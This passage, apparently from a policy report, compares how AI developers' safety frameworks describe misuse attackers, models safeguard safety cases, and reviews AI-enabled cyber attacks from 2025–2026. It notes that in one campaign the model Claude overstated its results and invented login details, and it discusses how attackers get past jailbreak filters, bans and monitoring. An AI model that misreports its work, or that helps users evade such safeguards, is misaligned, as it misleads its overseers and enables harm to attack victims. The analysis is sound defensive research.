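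The critics are right about the kind of help. A model that cut a competent team's work from five years to two might well have helped it "significantly" under version 3.1, but that would not be enough under version 3.3. Still, "strictly" goes too far, because Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it, which makes the threshold easier to reach. A team that already has money and PhDs also needs less from the model than a poorer team. Whether the threshold rose overall depends largely on whether a shortage of specialists is what holds such teams back. Anthropic thinks it is the main barrier, while Mowshowitz objects that the wording rests on the assumption that no other barrier matters.

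The new wording also excludes, without saying so, state programmes that already employ world-leading specialists. Such a programme has nobody for the model to replace, so speeding up its work can't bring a model over the threshold. Version 2.1 explicitly counted this kind of acceleration. In the same system card, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8 may save even experts substantial time, and that it is uncertain how much the model might speed up weapons development by people who already have the expertise. Anthropic considered this model less capable overall than Mythos Preview and ran only automated tests for weapons risks, so no experts tried working with it.

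### Novices, experts and people with few resources

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use other terms for the people a model helps. The OpenAI wording below comes from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising that framework.

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | With what | Compared with |
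|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | "An expert" | A highly dangerous new biological or chemical threat | Not stated in the threshold |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | CBRN attacks in reference scenarios, with severe harm | No generative AI |
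| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated in the threshold |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | New weapons, from design to deployment | The best AI models of 2023 |

OpenAI classifies people by training, while Google DeepMind classifies them by resources. A cult with ample money and no scientists is at most a novice by OpenAI's criteria, but it has more than the low to medium resources that Google DeepMind describes. A virologist with an ordinary salary is an expert by OpenAI's criteria but probably fits Google DeepMind's description. A model that helped only the cult or only the virologist could therefore cross one company's threshold but not the other's, even if the companies agreed on every fact about the model.

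OpenAI's threshold also doesn't define "expert", which could mean a recent PhD or one of the few hundred specialists Anthropic has in mind. OpenAI asks whether the model enables an expert to do something new, while Anthropic asks whether it can take an expert's place. OpenAI's question seems better for assessing a skilled person who is already dangerous, and Anthropic's for assessing a team that can't recruit an expert.

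OpenAI describes the people helped at the High level by their training, but it describes the resulting risk by the attackers' identity, as more frequent chemical or biological terrorism by "non-state actors". An officer in a small country's secret service could have the same background as a novice, and the model would help that officer just as much. The risk column would not cover an attack by the officer, though, because the officer works for a state.

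The last column of the table matters because uplift is measured against a baseline, and the companies use different baselines. Almost any current model adds a great deal compared with the tools of 2021, but it may add almost nothing compared with other models that people can already use. Google DeepMind considers other models only at a later step, when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a rival's equally capable model has a weaker safeguard, it treats that as a reason to think its own release adds less.

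Google DeepMind added lower thresholds in April 2026. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that these thresholds are meant to catch less extreme risks sooner. The new threshold for CBRN weapons describes the same actors as the earlier one and changes only the harm, from severe to significant.

OpenAI's thresholds for hacking hardly describe the person using the model. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the company's model Astra was the first to meet this threshold. If the model supplies the skill, the user's own skill matters less, and the remaining task is to describe who can get access to the model and past its safeguards.

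It is hard to tell how well any of these thresholds corresponds to real danger. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that the company's assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make biological weapons and can't definitively predict misuse.

### From testers' hours to successful attacks

After a model crosses a threshold, its developer has to argue that the safeguards are good enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which Google DeepMind's framework refers to, distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. The developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to help misusers or, if it has the ability, that safeguards keep them from using that ability.

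*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out an argument of the second kind for a hypothetical developer. The developer has to show that, with safeguards, the expected harm from large-scale misuse of its model stays below a set threshold. Three of the six authors were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

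The assumed attacker is a "novice", a lone individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. These criteria describe the novice's capability but not whom the novice works for.

The developer then measures how long the safeguards hold such people up:

1. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
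2. Testers try to get the model to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.
3. The developer records how many requests each tester gets answered as the hours pass, which gives one curve per tester.
4. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The developer adds that time to the first team's results whenever a tester would have been banned.
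5. The developer combines the curves and extends them to estimate how much time real misusers would lose.

An uplift model converts the lost time into harm. For any situation, the expected yearly harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a success, f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting t succeeds. Safeguards change p(t). If a novice makes Q requests a day and needs extra time E(r) to get r requests past the safeguards, then

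p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

The novice reaches the same chance of success as before, but later. The safeguards reduce harm because some novices give up in the meantime. The uplift is the expected harm with the safeguarded model minus the expected harm with no model.

Suppose, with invented figures, that ten novices a year make an attempt and each needs 90 answers from the model. At three answers a day, this takes 30 days without safeguards. If 60 per cent of novices would persist that long, and those who do have a 10 per cent chance of success, the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.6 a year. If safeguards add 60 days and only 10 per cent of novices would persist for 90 days, the expected number falls to 0.1. With no model at all, novices would need 180 days and only 2 per cent would persist, which gives 0.02. The safeguarded model's uplift is therefore 0.1 − 0.02,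 or 0.08 successes a year, which the developer multiplies by the average damage per success.

The result is very sensitive to the hours the testers spent. If real novices get past the safeguards twice as fast as the tests implied, they need 60 days instead of 90. If a quarter of them persist that long, there are 0.25 successes a year, and the uplift nearly triples, from 0.08 to 0.23.

Clymer and colleagues have testers keep looking for weaknesses while the model is in use, rather than relying on a single test before release. Once the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, they simulate a sudden failure in which someone releases a jailbreak that works for every request. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, because novices partway through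 an attempt still have much to do. That time depends on the figures chosen for the simulation, and it would be shorter for a faster kind of attack.

### Where real attackers differ from the testers

The safety case depends on a claim that individual testers are more competent on average than individual novices, have comparable resources and are well motivated. To support this claim, the developer hires people with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them large sums when they succeed and makes sure they hold no shares in the company. It also gives them at least as much information and money as a novice would have.

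This arrangement is sensible if the attackers really are novices. The claim doesn't cover a terrorist group that employs a professional jailbreaker, or the virologist. A separate claim addresses them, namely that the model can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular path. The only evidence the example gives for this second claim is specialists' judgement of tests of the model's abilities. The case therefore excludes everyone who isn't a novice, and it supports that exclusion with much less evidence than the rest of its argument.

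An attacker can exceed the description by having more money. The developer in the example pays people who report jailbreaks, and it buys jailbreaks on the black market if a novice could afford them. A group with $300,000 could pay more than the developer has planned for, keep the purchase secret and use the jailbreak until someone else finds the same weakness.

Attackers may also break laws that testers must obey. For example, someone planning mass murder might buy a stolen identity to open a new account. Clymer and colleagues have specialists adjust the test results for this difference, so part of the estimated delay comes from their opinion instead of measurement.

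Knowledge of the field is a deeper problem because it affects several parts of the calculation at once. A virologist needs fewer answers than a novice, can recognise a wrong one and may be able to repair it. Needing ten requests instead of ninety, the virologist could finish before the developer's month is up. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and leave fast attacks as an open question. Many cyber attacks are probably of that kind.

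Some differences favour the developer because they make the testers' task easier than a real novice's. Testers may take the requests in any order and begin with the easiest, whereas a real novice has to ask for things when the project needs them. Testers also learn their score after each submission, while a real novice gets no score and may spend weeks following a wrong answer.

The model also treats the number of attempts as fixed and each attempt as independent. Neither assumption quite holds if a jailbreak becomes famous, because it may attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and they would all be using the same method. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model and admit that some of its assumptions are false and its parameters highly uncertain, though they think developers can choose cautious values for every parameter. Because the assumptions are explicit, anyone who thinks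 $30,000 is too low can change the figure and see what else in the argument has to change.

### Fifty hours of skilled work

Anthropic had to make such an argument for a real model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers the model's protection against misuse for CBRN weapons and is less quantitative than the example. The company considered it impossible to quantify the risk confidently. It aimed instead to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone make such weapons and to put significant obstacles in the way of that help.

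Anthropic's public report assumes attackers with basic scientific backgrounds who would need substantial help, meaning dozens of queries over weeks or months. It doesn't specify their budget or group size, and it leaves out the details of the threat models, which Anthropic keeps internal.

The report divides attackers by how they get the model's help, so a student and a spy who buy the same jailbreak fall into the same category. Anthropic worried most about attackers using jailbreaks that anyone can find online, and expected effective ones to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It judged the other routes unlikely: finding a secret jailbreak, buying one, abusing a trusted customer's exemption from the filters, stealing the weights, using weights that someone else stole, or asking only harmless-looking questions.

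Anthropic's evidence of how much effort attackers need comes from a public challenge on an earlier version of its filters. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, four got past them on all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours in total, and none found a jailbreak that got answers to most of the questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

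Fifty hours is little more than a working week. That time alone would add only a point or two to Common Criteria's score for attack potential, and attackers in RAND's second-lowest class have several weeks. The rarity of the skill is more reassuring, since only about one in 85 of those who passed the first question finished. A group of ten such people would have roughly an 11 per cent chance of including at least one who could finish. For a group of a hundred, the chance is about 69 per cent, and one success is enough if the person who finds it shares it.

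A whole weapons project may take the attacker longer, because Anthropic can often repair its filters within one to ten days of learning about a jailbreak. If a project took 90 days and Anthropic closed each jailbreak after ten days, the attacker would need nine jailbreaks, or 450 hours of work at the average rate. This assumes Anthropic notices each jailbreak. An attacker who tells nobody and asks few questions might be able to use the first one for much longer.

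The four successes are also not direct evidence about the product Anthropic released. Its filters were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic warned that these changes might make them easier to defeat. However, a release candidate blocked 98.3 per cent of a collection of earlier attacks, compared with 93.1 per cent for a previous system that had withstood thousands of hours of testing. Both figures date from 2025, and results on old attacks are weak evidence of how well a system will block new ones.

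Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000 for jailbreaks that work across the whole subject. For 50 hours of work, the top reward comes to $520 an hour. The cult could easily offer more than the top reward, but a novice, as Clymer and colleagues define one, could barely do so and would then have almost nothing left for equipment. The price of a jailbreak therefore gives some idea of which attackers the safeguards deter, as long as the sellers care mostly about money.

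Anthropic also tested whether a jailbreak would help people plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. The 24 participants had scientific training but no experience of biology. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group whose model had no safeguards did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group, which had an extra day because of technical problems, did only about as well as the internet group.

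This suggests that the jailbreak damaged the answers so much that they were of little use to beginners. However, a moderate difference can easily go undetected with groups of eight, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks do the same damage. By design, the participants also matched the attackers in Anthropic's threshold, so the result can't be extended to people who know biology, who might have noticed what was missing from the answers and supplied it themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is lower against threats that require only a little guidance.

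In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic set its own testers the more ambitious goal of becoming better at finding possible jailbreaks than all the participants in its established reward programmes combined. This standard is useful against a scattered crowd of amateurs but less informative about a well-funded team that works in secret and never claims a reward.

### Customers with permission and employees

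Identity does matter when a developer decides whom to trust. Vaccine researchers, for example, may need answers that the filters would block. Anthropic exempts some customers after manually checking that their organisation is legitimate, that they comply with its policies and that they handle information securely. It has to ask who they are because a good vaccine researcher and a dangerous one have much the same skills.

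But such a check shows only that Anthropic approved the organisation. Some people who use its account may be dishonest, or someone may have stolen its key. Anthropic treats both as ways of attacking the system and monitors trusted customers for them. Its claim about exemptions would be easier to test if it described what an attacker would have to obtain, such as one customer's key for a week, instead of excluding "trusted users".

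Employees may be able to use a model without defeating the public safeguards. Google DeepMind currently considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against employees who might misuse a model for weapons, hacking or manipulation. Clymer and colleagues assume their novice is an outsider, and no amount of testing the public product would reveal what an employee could do with an internal version.

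### Whether states can be left out

The usual argument for leaving states out of a claim about misuse is that a model adds little to what they already have. This argument is fairly convincing for a government with an established chemical weapons programme, because its chemists don't need a chatbot to explain known agents. Such a government also has reasons to avoid a foreign company's product, which may record its questions, and it could run a freely downloadable model on its own computers instead.

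The argument is much weaker as a general claim about states, because it concerns laboratories that already have the people and equipment, and only some states have those. When Anthropic wrote about "moderately resourced state programs" in 2025, it assumed that a sufficiently capable model could help them substantially. A poor country with a handful of trained biologists may have less to work with than a large drug company, and may gain more from a model.

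Experts may save time with Claude Opus 4.8 even in well-equipped laboratories. Anthropic is uncertain how much the model could speed up their work, which is hard to reconcile with a confident claim that they would gain little. Its trial with 24 beginners doesn't help, because measuring what the model would contribute to a state programme requires comparing experienced scientists with and without it. Such a trial would be expensive and might produce dangerous information. That danger is a good reason not to publish the trial in full, but it doesn't justify assuming the result.

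Whether a claim should cover states also depends on the harm. A model like Astra, which can find unknown flaws by itself, could add capacity even to a skilled intelligence agency, and Anthropic's recommendations for models that automate AI research already cover state-backed users. A company that excludes states from its claim about chemical weapons therefore needs a new argument to exclude them from its other claims.

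A state might also pass on what it obtains. Unlike the weight-theft scope clause, the safeguards report discusses an attacker who steals the weights and makes an unprotected model widely available. Anthropic thought this unlikely, partly because it expected to notice such a model and have it shut down. That might work if a website offered the model as a service, but would be unlikely to work once thousands of people had downloaded the weights. Someone could also pass on a jailbreak, which is much smaller than the weights, or just the model's answers.

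Excluding attackers by capability would avoid most of these difficulties. A developer could write, "We do not claim to prevent additional harm by groups that already have specialists in making this kind of weapon and laboratories equipped for it." This excludes an established state programme and a private organisation with similar staff and laboratories, but still covers the small country and the cult. The developer would still have to specify which weapons the exclusion applies to and show that the excluded groups would gain little from the model.

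## When AI tools raise an attacker's capability: cases from 2025 and 2026

Tier schemes use attackers' skill, staff, time and money to estimate what they can do. This worked reasonably well while skilled labour was scarce, because ten professionals could do things that one amateur could not. Attackers can now use AI for some of that work, through access they have bought from an AI company or stolen, so a small team may be able to do what used to take a large one.

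Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which can see what attackers do with its model Claude but not with other companies' models. It also publishes the most notable cases, so they are better evidence of what attackers can do with AI than of what they usually do.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, the company's AI programming tool, to break into organisations. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an accusation that China rejected. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

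The operators chose the targets, told Claude they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences, and approved the main steps. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and an operator for two to ten minutes.

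People who do only a tenth to a fifth of the work themselves can take on five to ten times as much. RAND's headcount limit is one person at OC2 and ten at OC3, so at the upper end the model would make up for almost the whole difference in staff. The real saving was probably smaller, because some of Claude's work was useless. Its reports often overstated results and sometimes contained invented ones, such as login details that did not work, so the operators had to check them.

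Anthropic calls the group "well-resourced" but gives no headcount or budget. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools, and its custom software mostly connected those tools to Claude. The group seems to have handed its access to other teams afterwards, which suggests a larger organisation. Otherwise, the main sign of its resources is the number of targets it attacked at once, and an AI model can make attacks on that many targets possible.

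Leaving aside the group's state label, its tools suggest the Defense Science Board's Tier II, whose members build on publicly known flaws. Its search for weaknesses in each target's own systems suggests Tier III, and the scale of the operation suggests Tier IV. Nothing Anthropic described required the sabotaged products of Tier V or the legal cover and intercepted communications of RAND's OC4, so the evidence supports a level of about OC3 at most. The group may be capable of more, since strong attackers often use simple methods. But a security claim that covered OC3 would include this operation, while one that excluded "state actors" would not.

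### Criminals and a lone hacktivist

A year later, criminals and lone individuals were working in much the same way. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes several people whom the company suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for login keys that developers had left inside. This person also used a separate program to gather stolen access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The keys and tokens led to most of the break-ins that Anthropic linked to this person. The same person accidentally exposed the address of one of their own servers. Another suspected affiliate used AI agents for nearly all of the work of taking more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over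 40 companies, in about 34 hours.

Anthropic calls these criminals "advanced", but also found that they often may not understand the systems they steal from. They set a general goal and leave the details to the model. "Advanced" could describe the person, the model or the two together, so a security claim that uses the word is ambiguous.

The clearest case of one person doing a team's work is that of a hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. They broke into at least 14 of their 42 targets and used a previously undocumented flaw in website software against at least four. They also built a search engine that combined stolen records and let anyone look up people linked to a political movement by name. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, so the keys' owners paid for the computing.

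The hacktivist belongs near the bottom of RAND's scale based on headcount and spending, but in the Defense Science Board's Tier III based on the use of an unknown flaw. Anthropic presents the case as AI turning low-level hacktivists into advanced attackers, but it doesn't report what this one could do without AI. The hacktivist may already have been a good programmer. The case is therefore strong evidence that one person can do what used to take several, but weaker evidence that the person can be unskilled.

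The hacktivist got into a third of the targets, apparently a higher success rate than the state-sponsored group's. That doesn't mean the hacktivist was more capable, because a small political organisation is probably easier to break into than a large technology company.

### An attempt to rank attackers again

If skill and staff have become less informative, analysts need another way to tell which attackers are dangerous. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for one by studying 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account out of 100 by adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage.

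When technical skill was taken out of the total, its correlation with what remained was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation. The correlation for the number of techniques an attacker used was similar, at 0.27. The median account used 16 techniques, which might have suggested a well-resourced group five years earlier. The espionage group used 30, but several low-risk accounts used more. Asking the model for help moving between machines inside a victim's network was a better marker. The 54 accounts that did so averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole sample.

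These figures don't prove that skill has stopped mattering. The score measures how worrying someone's use of AI is, not how likely the attack is to succeed, so an expert who needs little from Claude may get a low score and still be very dangerous. The sample also contains only people Anthropic caught. Guru and colleagues don't translate their scores into RAND's levels or any other tiers. They found that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the two halves of the year, though better detection may explain part of the increase. They think attackers moved towards riskier activities without having to become more skilled.

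### HAWK on RAND's scale

A weakness in HAWK was found through research rather than an attack. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for showing that a message or website is genuine. Its designers, an international team that included researchers at Leiden, meant it to withstand future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). NIST was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it.

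*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how one researcher and a group of agents running Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on the HAWK signature scheme. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage charges. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the branch of cryptography behind HAWK, and mostly gave the kind of advice a project manager gives. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, but a second worked out how to use it, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that the attack worked.

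The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had thought.

RAND's levels apply to operations against a target, so a mathematical result has no level of its own. But suppose that an attacker had made this discovery as part of an operation. RAND's criteria would point to three different levels:

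| Criterion | The HAWK result | Lowest level that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | One person | OC1 |
| Budget | About $100,000 | OC3 |
| Expertise ahead of the public state of the art | A better attack than reviewers had found in two years | OC5 |

The time, two and a half days, fits OC1 as well. The OC5 entry is the most doubtful, because that level requires expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and a single result can't show how long other researchers would have needed. Even without that entry, headcount and budget are two levels apart.

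The discovery would fit OC3 as a whole if that level's ten professionals, with $1 million and several months, could have made it. They probably couldn't have without Mythos Preview, since specialists had missed the weakness, but with the model they could have paid for ten searches like this one. Whether the discovery fits OC3 therefore depends on whether the team has the model, and RAND's 2024 definitions don't specify which AI models a team can use.

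Money alone would not have bought access to the model in July 2026, because Anthropic had not put it on general sale. Attackers know that such access is valuable. Anthropic describes a criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, and failed every time. In RAND's scheme, model access fits most naturally under infrastructure, alongside servers and ready-made exploits. Such access matters particularly for weight theft, because a thief who copies a model that is good at finding flaws has a better tool for the next theft.

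Anthropic's researchers could run the HAWK attack and see that it worked. The company's other main result that day, a faster attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, required far too much computation to run. Claude found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an outside commentary, also describes the two results as very different in quality. Intruders can check much of their work by trying it, as with HAWK. For example, they can test a stolen password by logging in. A lack of expertise therefore hinders a thief using AI less than it hinders a scientist who has to be sure of a proof.

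### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has described more ordinary attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that since September the NCSC had seen many more attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, first used by security testers, let AI models carry out much of a break-in. Attackers combine them with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers.

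The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) mainly concludes that the frameworks work faster than people but exploited no new weaknesses. They also search exhaustively and cost little to run, but the agency thought they gave typical attackers no capability that was previously out of reach. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen. The frameworks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later ones might be stealthier.

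Anthropic, by contrast, wrote in September that AI gives non-state attackers capabilities that only states used to have. The two disagree partly because the NCSC used "capability" to mean new kinds of attack, while Anthropic mostly meant how much an attacker can get done, and agreed that the attacks were familiar. The hacktivist's undocumented flaw fits the NCSC's account less well, but Anthropic selected that case, and the NCSC was describing the typical attacker.

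With AI tools, attackers can use familiar attacks to defeat defences that used to work. Some companies are safe from opportunists mainly because nobody has the patience to check all their forgotten servers. An attacker with an AI attack framework can check them all, so a company's claim to withstand attackers in RAND's OC1 or OC2 categories may become false.

"Not novel" may not remain true for long either. The NCSC's November account covered attacks that had already happened. A week later, in December, the NCSC called a test result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. Attackers may take some time to match that result, but a security claim has to hold in the meantime.

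### Which parts of a description go stale

Headcounts and time limits both become outdated quickly as measures of an attacker's capability. The number of people is a less and less reliable guide to how much work they can do. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a limit of "several weeks" now allows far more than it did in 2024.

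The distinction between known and unknown flaws is also becoming less useful for classifying attackers. It separates the Defense Science Board's Tier II from Tier III, and unknown flaws, or zero-days, helped define the groups that Anthropic's ASL-3 list excluded. In September 2026, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search for flaws around the clock. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some of these may not be real, but the group confirmed several others in its own laboratory. When a small group can find zero-days this way, having one no longer shows that an attacker is rare.

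Budgets stay useful for somewhat longer as a way to define attacker levels. Whatever $10,000 buys, $1 million buys about a hundred times as much, so the levels stay in the same order even as each becomes more dangerous. The hacktivist case shows a gap in this measure, because stolen computing costs the thief nothing. Counting that computing at its market price would close most of the gap.

The need for physical access or legal powers should remain a barrier to attackers the longest. A model can't give an outsider an employee's badge, a place on a chip maker's production line or a government's power to intercept communications. It may help an attacker deceive or bribe someone who has these things, but the attacker still has to find that person and get their cooperation. The boundary between OC3 and OC4, which partly depends on such powers, should therefore move more slowly than the boundaries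 below it. The need for passwords and keys is a less durable barrier, as the search through 1.8 million apps shows.

The strongest states can also use AI, perhaps better than other attackers. In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC expected that only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced operations, while most other groups would adapt commercial and open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya gave much the same assessment in 2026. The public cases partly contradict this view, since the espionage group relied on a commercial product and a lone hacktivist used one to exploit an undocumented flaw. But the most advanced state operations are the least likely to become public. AI may have made both gangs and leading intelligence services more dangerous without changing the gap between them.

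A developer can make a capability description last longer by stating which AI tools it assumes attackers have. If the description specifies a fixed set of tools, such as those of 2024, real attackers will eventually have better ones than the claim covers. If it assumes the best models on general sale at any given time, customers learn more about their current safety, but any major model release could make the claim false, so the developer would have to keep repeating its tests.

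### Whether identity labels last longer

A foreign ministry's hackers are still state actors when their tools improve, and attackers' motives also seem fairly stable. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Anthropic considers intent, not sophistication, the main difference between state-sponsored groups and criminals. These labels help predict who will attack. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the head of the NCSC blames hostile states for three quarters of the attacks on British infrastructure, so a power company should probably plan for state attackers.

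The capability a label implies is much less stable. "Non-state actors" now include a lone hacktivist who knows of an undocumented vulnerability and has a team of AI agents, so a 2024 promise to withstand all non-state actors has become harder to keep.

AI also makes the labels harder to apply. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* points out that for decades, investigators took a sophisticated operation as a sign that a state was behind it. Anthropic no longer considers that sign reliable. The attacker's choice of tools may not show whether a state is involved either, since the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the framework then getting the most attention.

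Investigators still have other clues to who an attacker is. Anthropic linked one group to Russian espionage through an operator's language, the group's targets and its resemblance to a group that others had already identified. The group used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it, but investigators could still see whom it was targeting.

The Chinese-speaking group with the zero-days is harder to label. CyberScoop describes it as two undergraduates, whereas Anthropic identified several operators, two of them undergraduates. One of the students was applying for an offensive hacking job at a security company. Anthropic calls the operation espionage because the group scouted foreign government networks and collected material that would interest a state, but all its hands-on break-ins were against victims in China. An analyst placing such a group by capability needs to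 know roughly how many people it has, which models they use and what they have found. Whether an exclusion for "state actors" applies depends on whom the students were working for, if anyone.

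## Capability or identity: the schemes compared on the same attackers

i-Soon, a private Chinese company, is a useful first case for comparing the schemes because it hacked cheaply for state agencies. Outsiders rarely learn for certain whom hackers work for, but they learned a good deal about i-Soon in February 2024, when somebody posted more than 570 of its internal files online, including price lists, contracts and staff chats. The other three cases are a criminal group that buys zero-days, a cloud provider's employee with access to model weights, and a lone user directing AI agents.

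### A contractor with a price list

i-Soon's main customers were China's police ministry and its ministry of state security. In the US Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, prosecutors charge eight people who worked for the company and two police officers. They allege that i-Soon worked for at least 43 of the two ministries' bureaus and charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. A local government paid less than $15,000 for access to a private website of Vietnam's traffic police, according to the Star Tribune. China's embassy in Washington suggested that the American allegations were a "smear", Fortune (2025) reports.

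i-Soon's skill is hard to judge from its leaked files, which Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, examined in *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024). In a sales presentation, i-Soon promised teams of more than 70 people, but in chats its staff mentioned low wages and difficulty finding qualified employees. The company also advertised an "arsenal" of zero-days. Yet the BfV found that it held only the lowest of three partnership grades with a state database of software flaws, a grade that required it to supply at least five ordinary flaws a year.

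i-Soon's results were also mixed. In 2017 its staff sent fake emails to more than 100 accounts at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency and failed to get in. However, an analyst who studied the leaked files counted 14 governments among the company's targets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

i-Soon didn't always wait for orders. According to the US Department of Justice, it sometimes hacked on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. Its staff broke into the email server of a large American religious organisation, and the conspirators tried to sell access to the inboxes to both ministries. At least one agency showed interest and gave further directions. A private speculation thus became a state operation partway through. Not every such venture paid off. BfV describes a chat in which clients turned down data about NATO's secretary general.

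The state also gave its contractors help that doesn't appear in their prices. In May 2017 a police officer gave i-Soon the administrator's login for the website of a New York publication critical of the Chinese Communist Party. Margin Research's *Same Same, but Different* (2024) concludes from the leak that the police ministry probably also receives software flaws from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. If a flaw isn't yet ready to use, the ministry passes it to private firms to develop further.

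i-Soon was one of hundreds of such companies. DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* describes another, whose tools catalogue millions of foreign internet addresses and organisations. "State contractor" says little about the means of any particular company.

### What criminals can buy

British officials have warned for several years that buyers can get intrusion tools they could not build. In April 2023 the NCSC judged that the mercenary hacking market offered products comparable to those of government hacking groups, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Oliver Dowden, then a senior minister, said that only a handful of powerful states used to have such tools. The NCSC counted at least 80 countries that had bought spyware in ten years, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC warns about the proliferation of commercial cyber tools and services*.

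The NCSC expected the market to keep growing. Annabel W (2024), who leads a team of NCSC analysts, forecast attacks from a less predictable range of attackers. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) adds that sellers increasingly offer spyware and remote-access software, developed for governments or companies, on the open market.

This is better evidence about small states than about criminals. The NCSC assesses that the main customers for zero-days are states and the companies that sell intrusion tools to them. i-Soon's contract books likewise list its customers under police, state security, the military and other companies. Some criminals could afford i-Soon's products, which BfV found listed at about €3,500 to €103,000. BfV also thought untrained people could use them. But a gang may not need to buy a secret flaw, because attackers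 now exploit newly disclosed ones within days, according to the NCSC. The criminal group in this comparison is plausible, though probably unusual.

### Four attackers under six wordings

Suppose that each of these attackers wants to steal an AI developer's weights. The details are invented.

- The contractor is a company like i-Soon. A state agency orders the theft and pays $75,000, and eight experienced employees work on it for three months. The agency supplies nothing else.
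- The criminal group has six members of ordinary skill, who spend $500,000 on an exploit for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.
- The cloud employee is a technician who can log in to the servers that run the model, and who acts alone for money.
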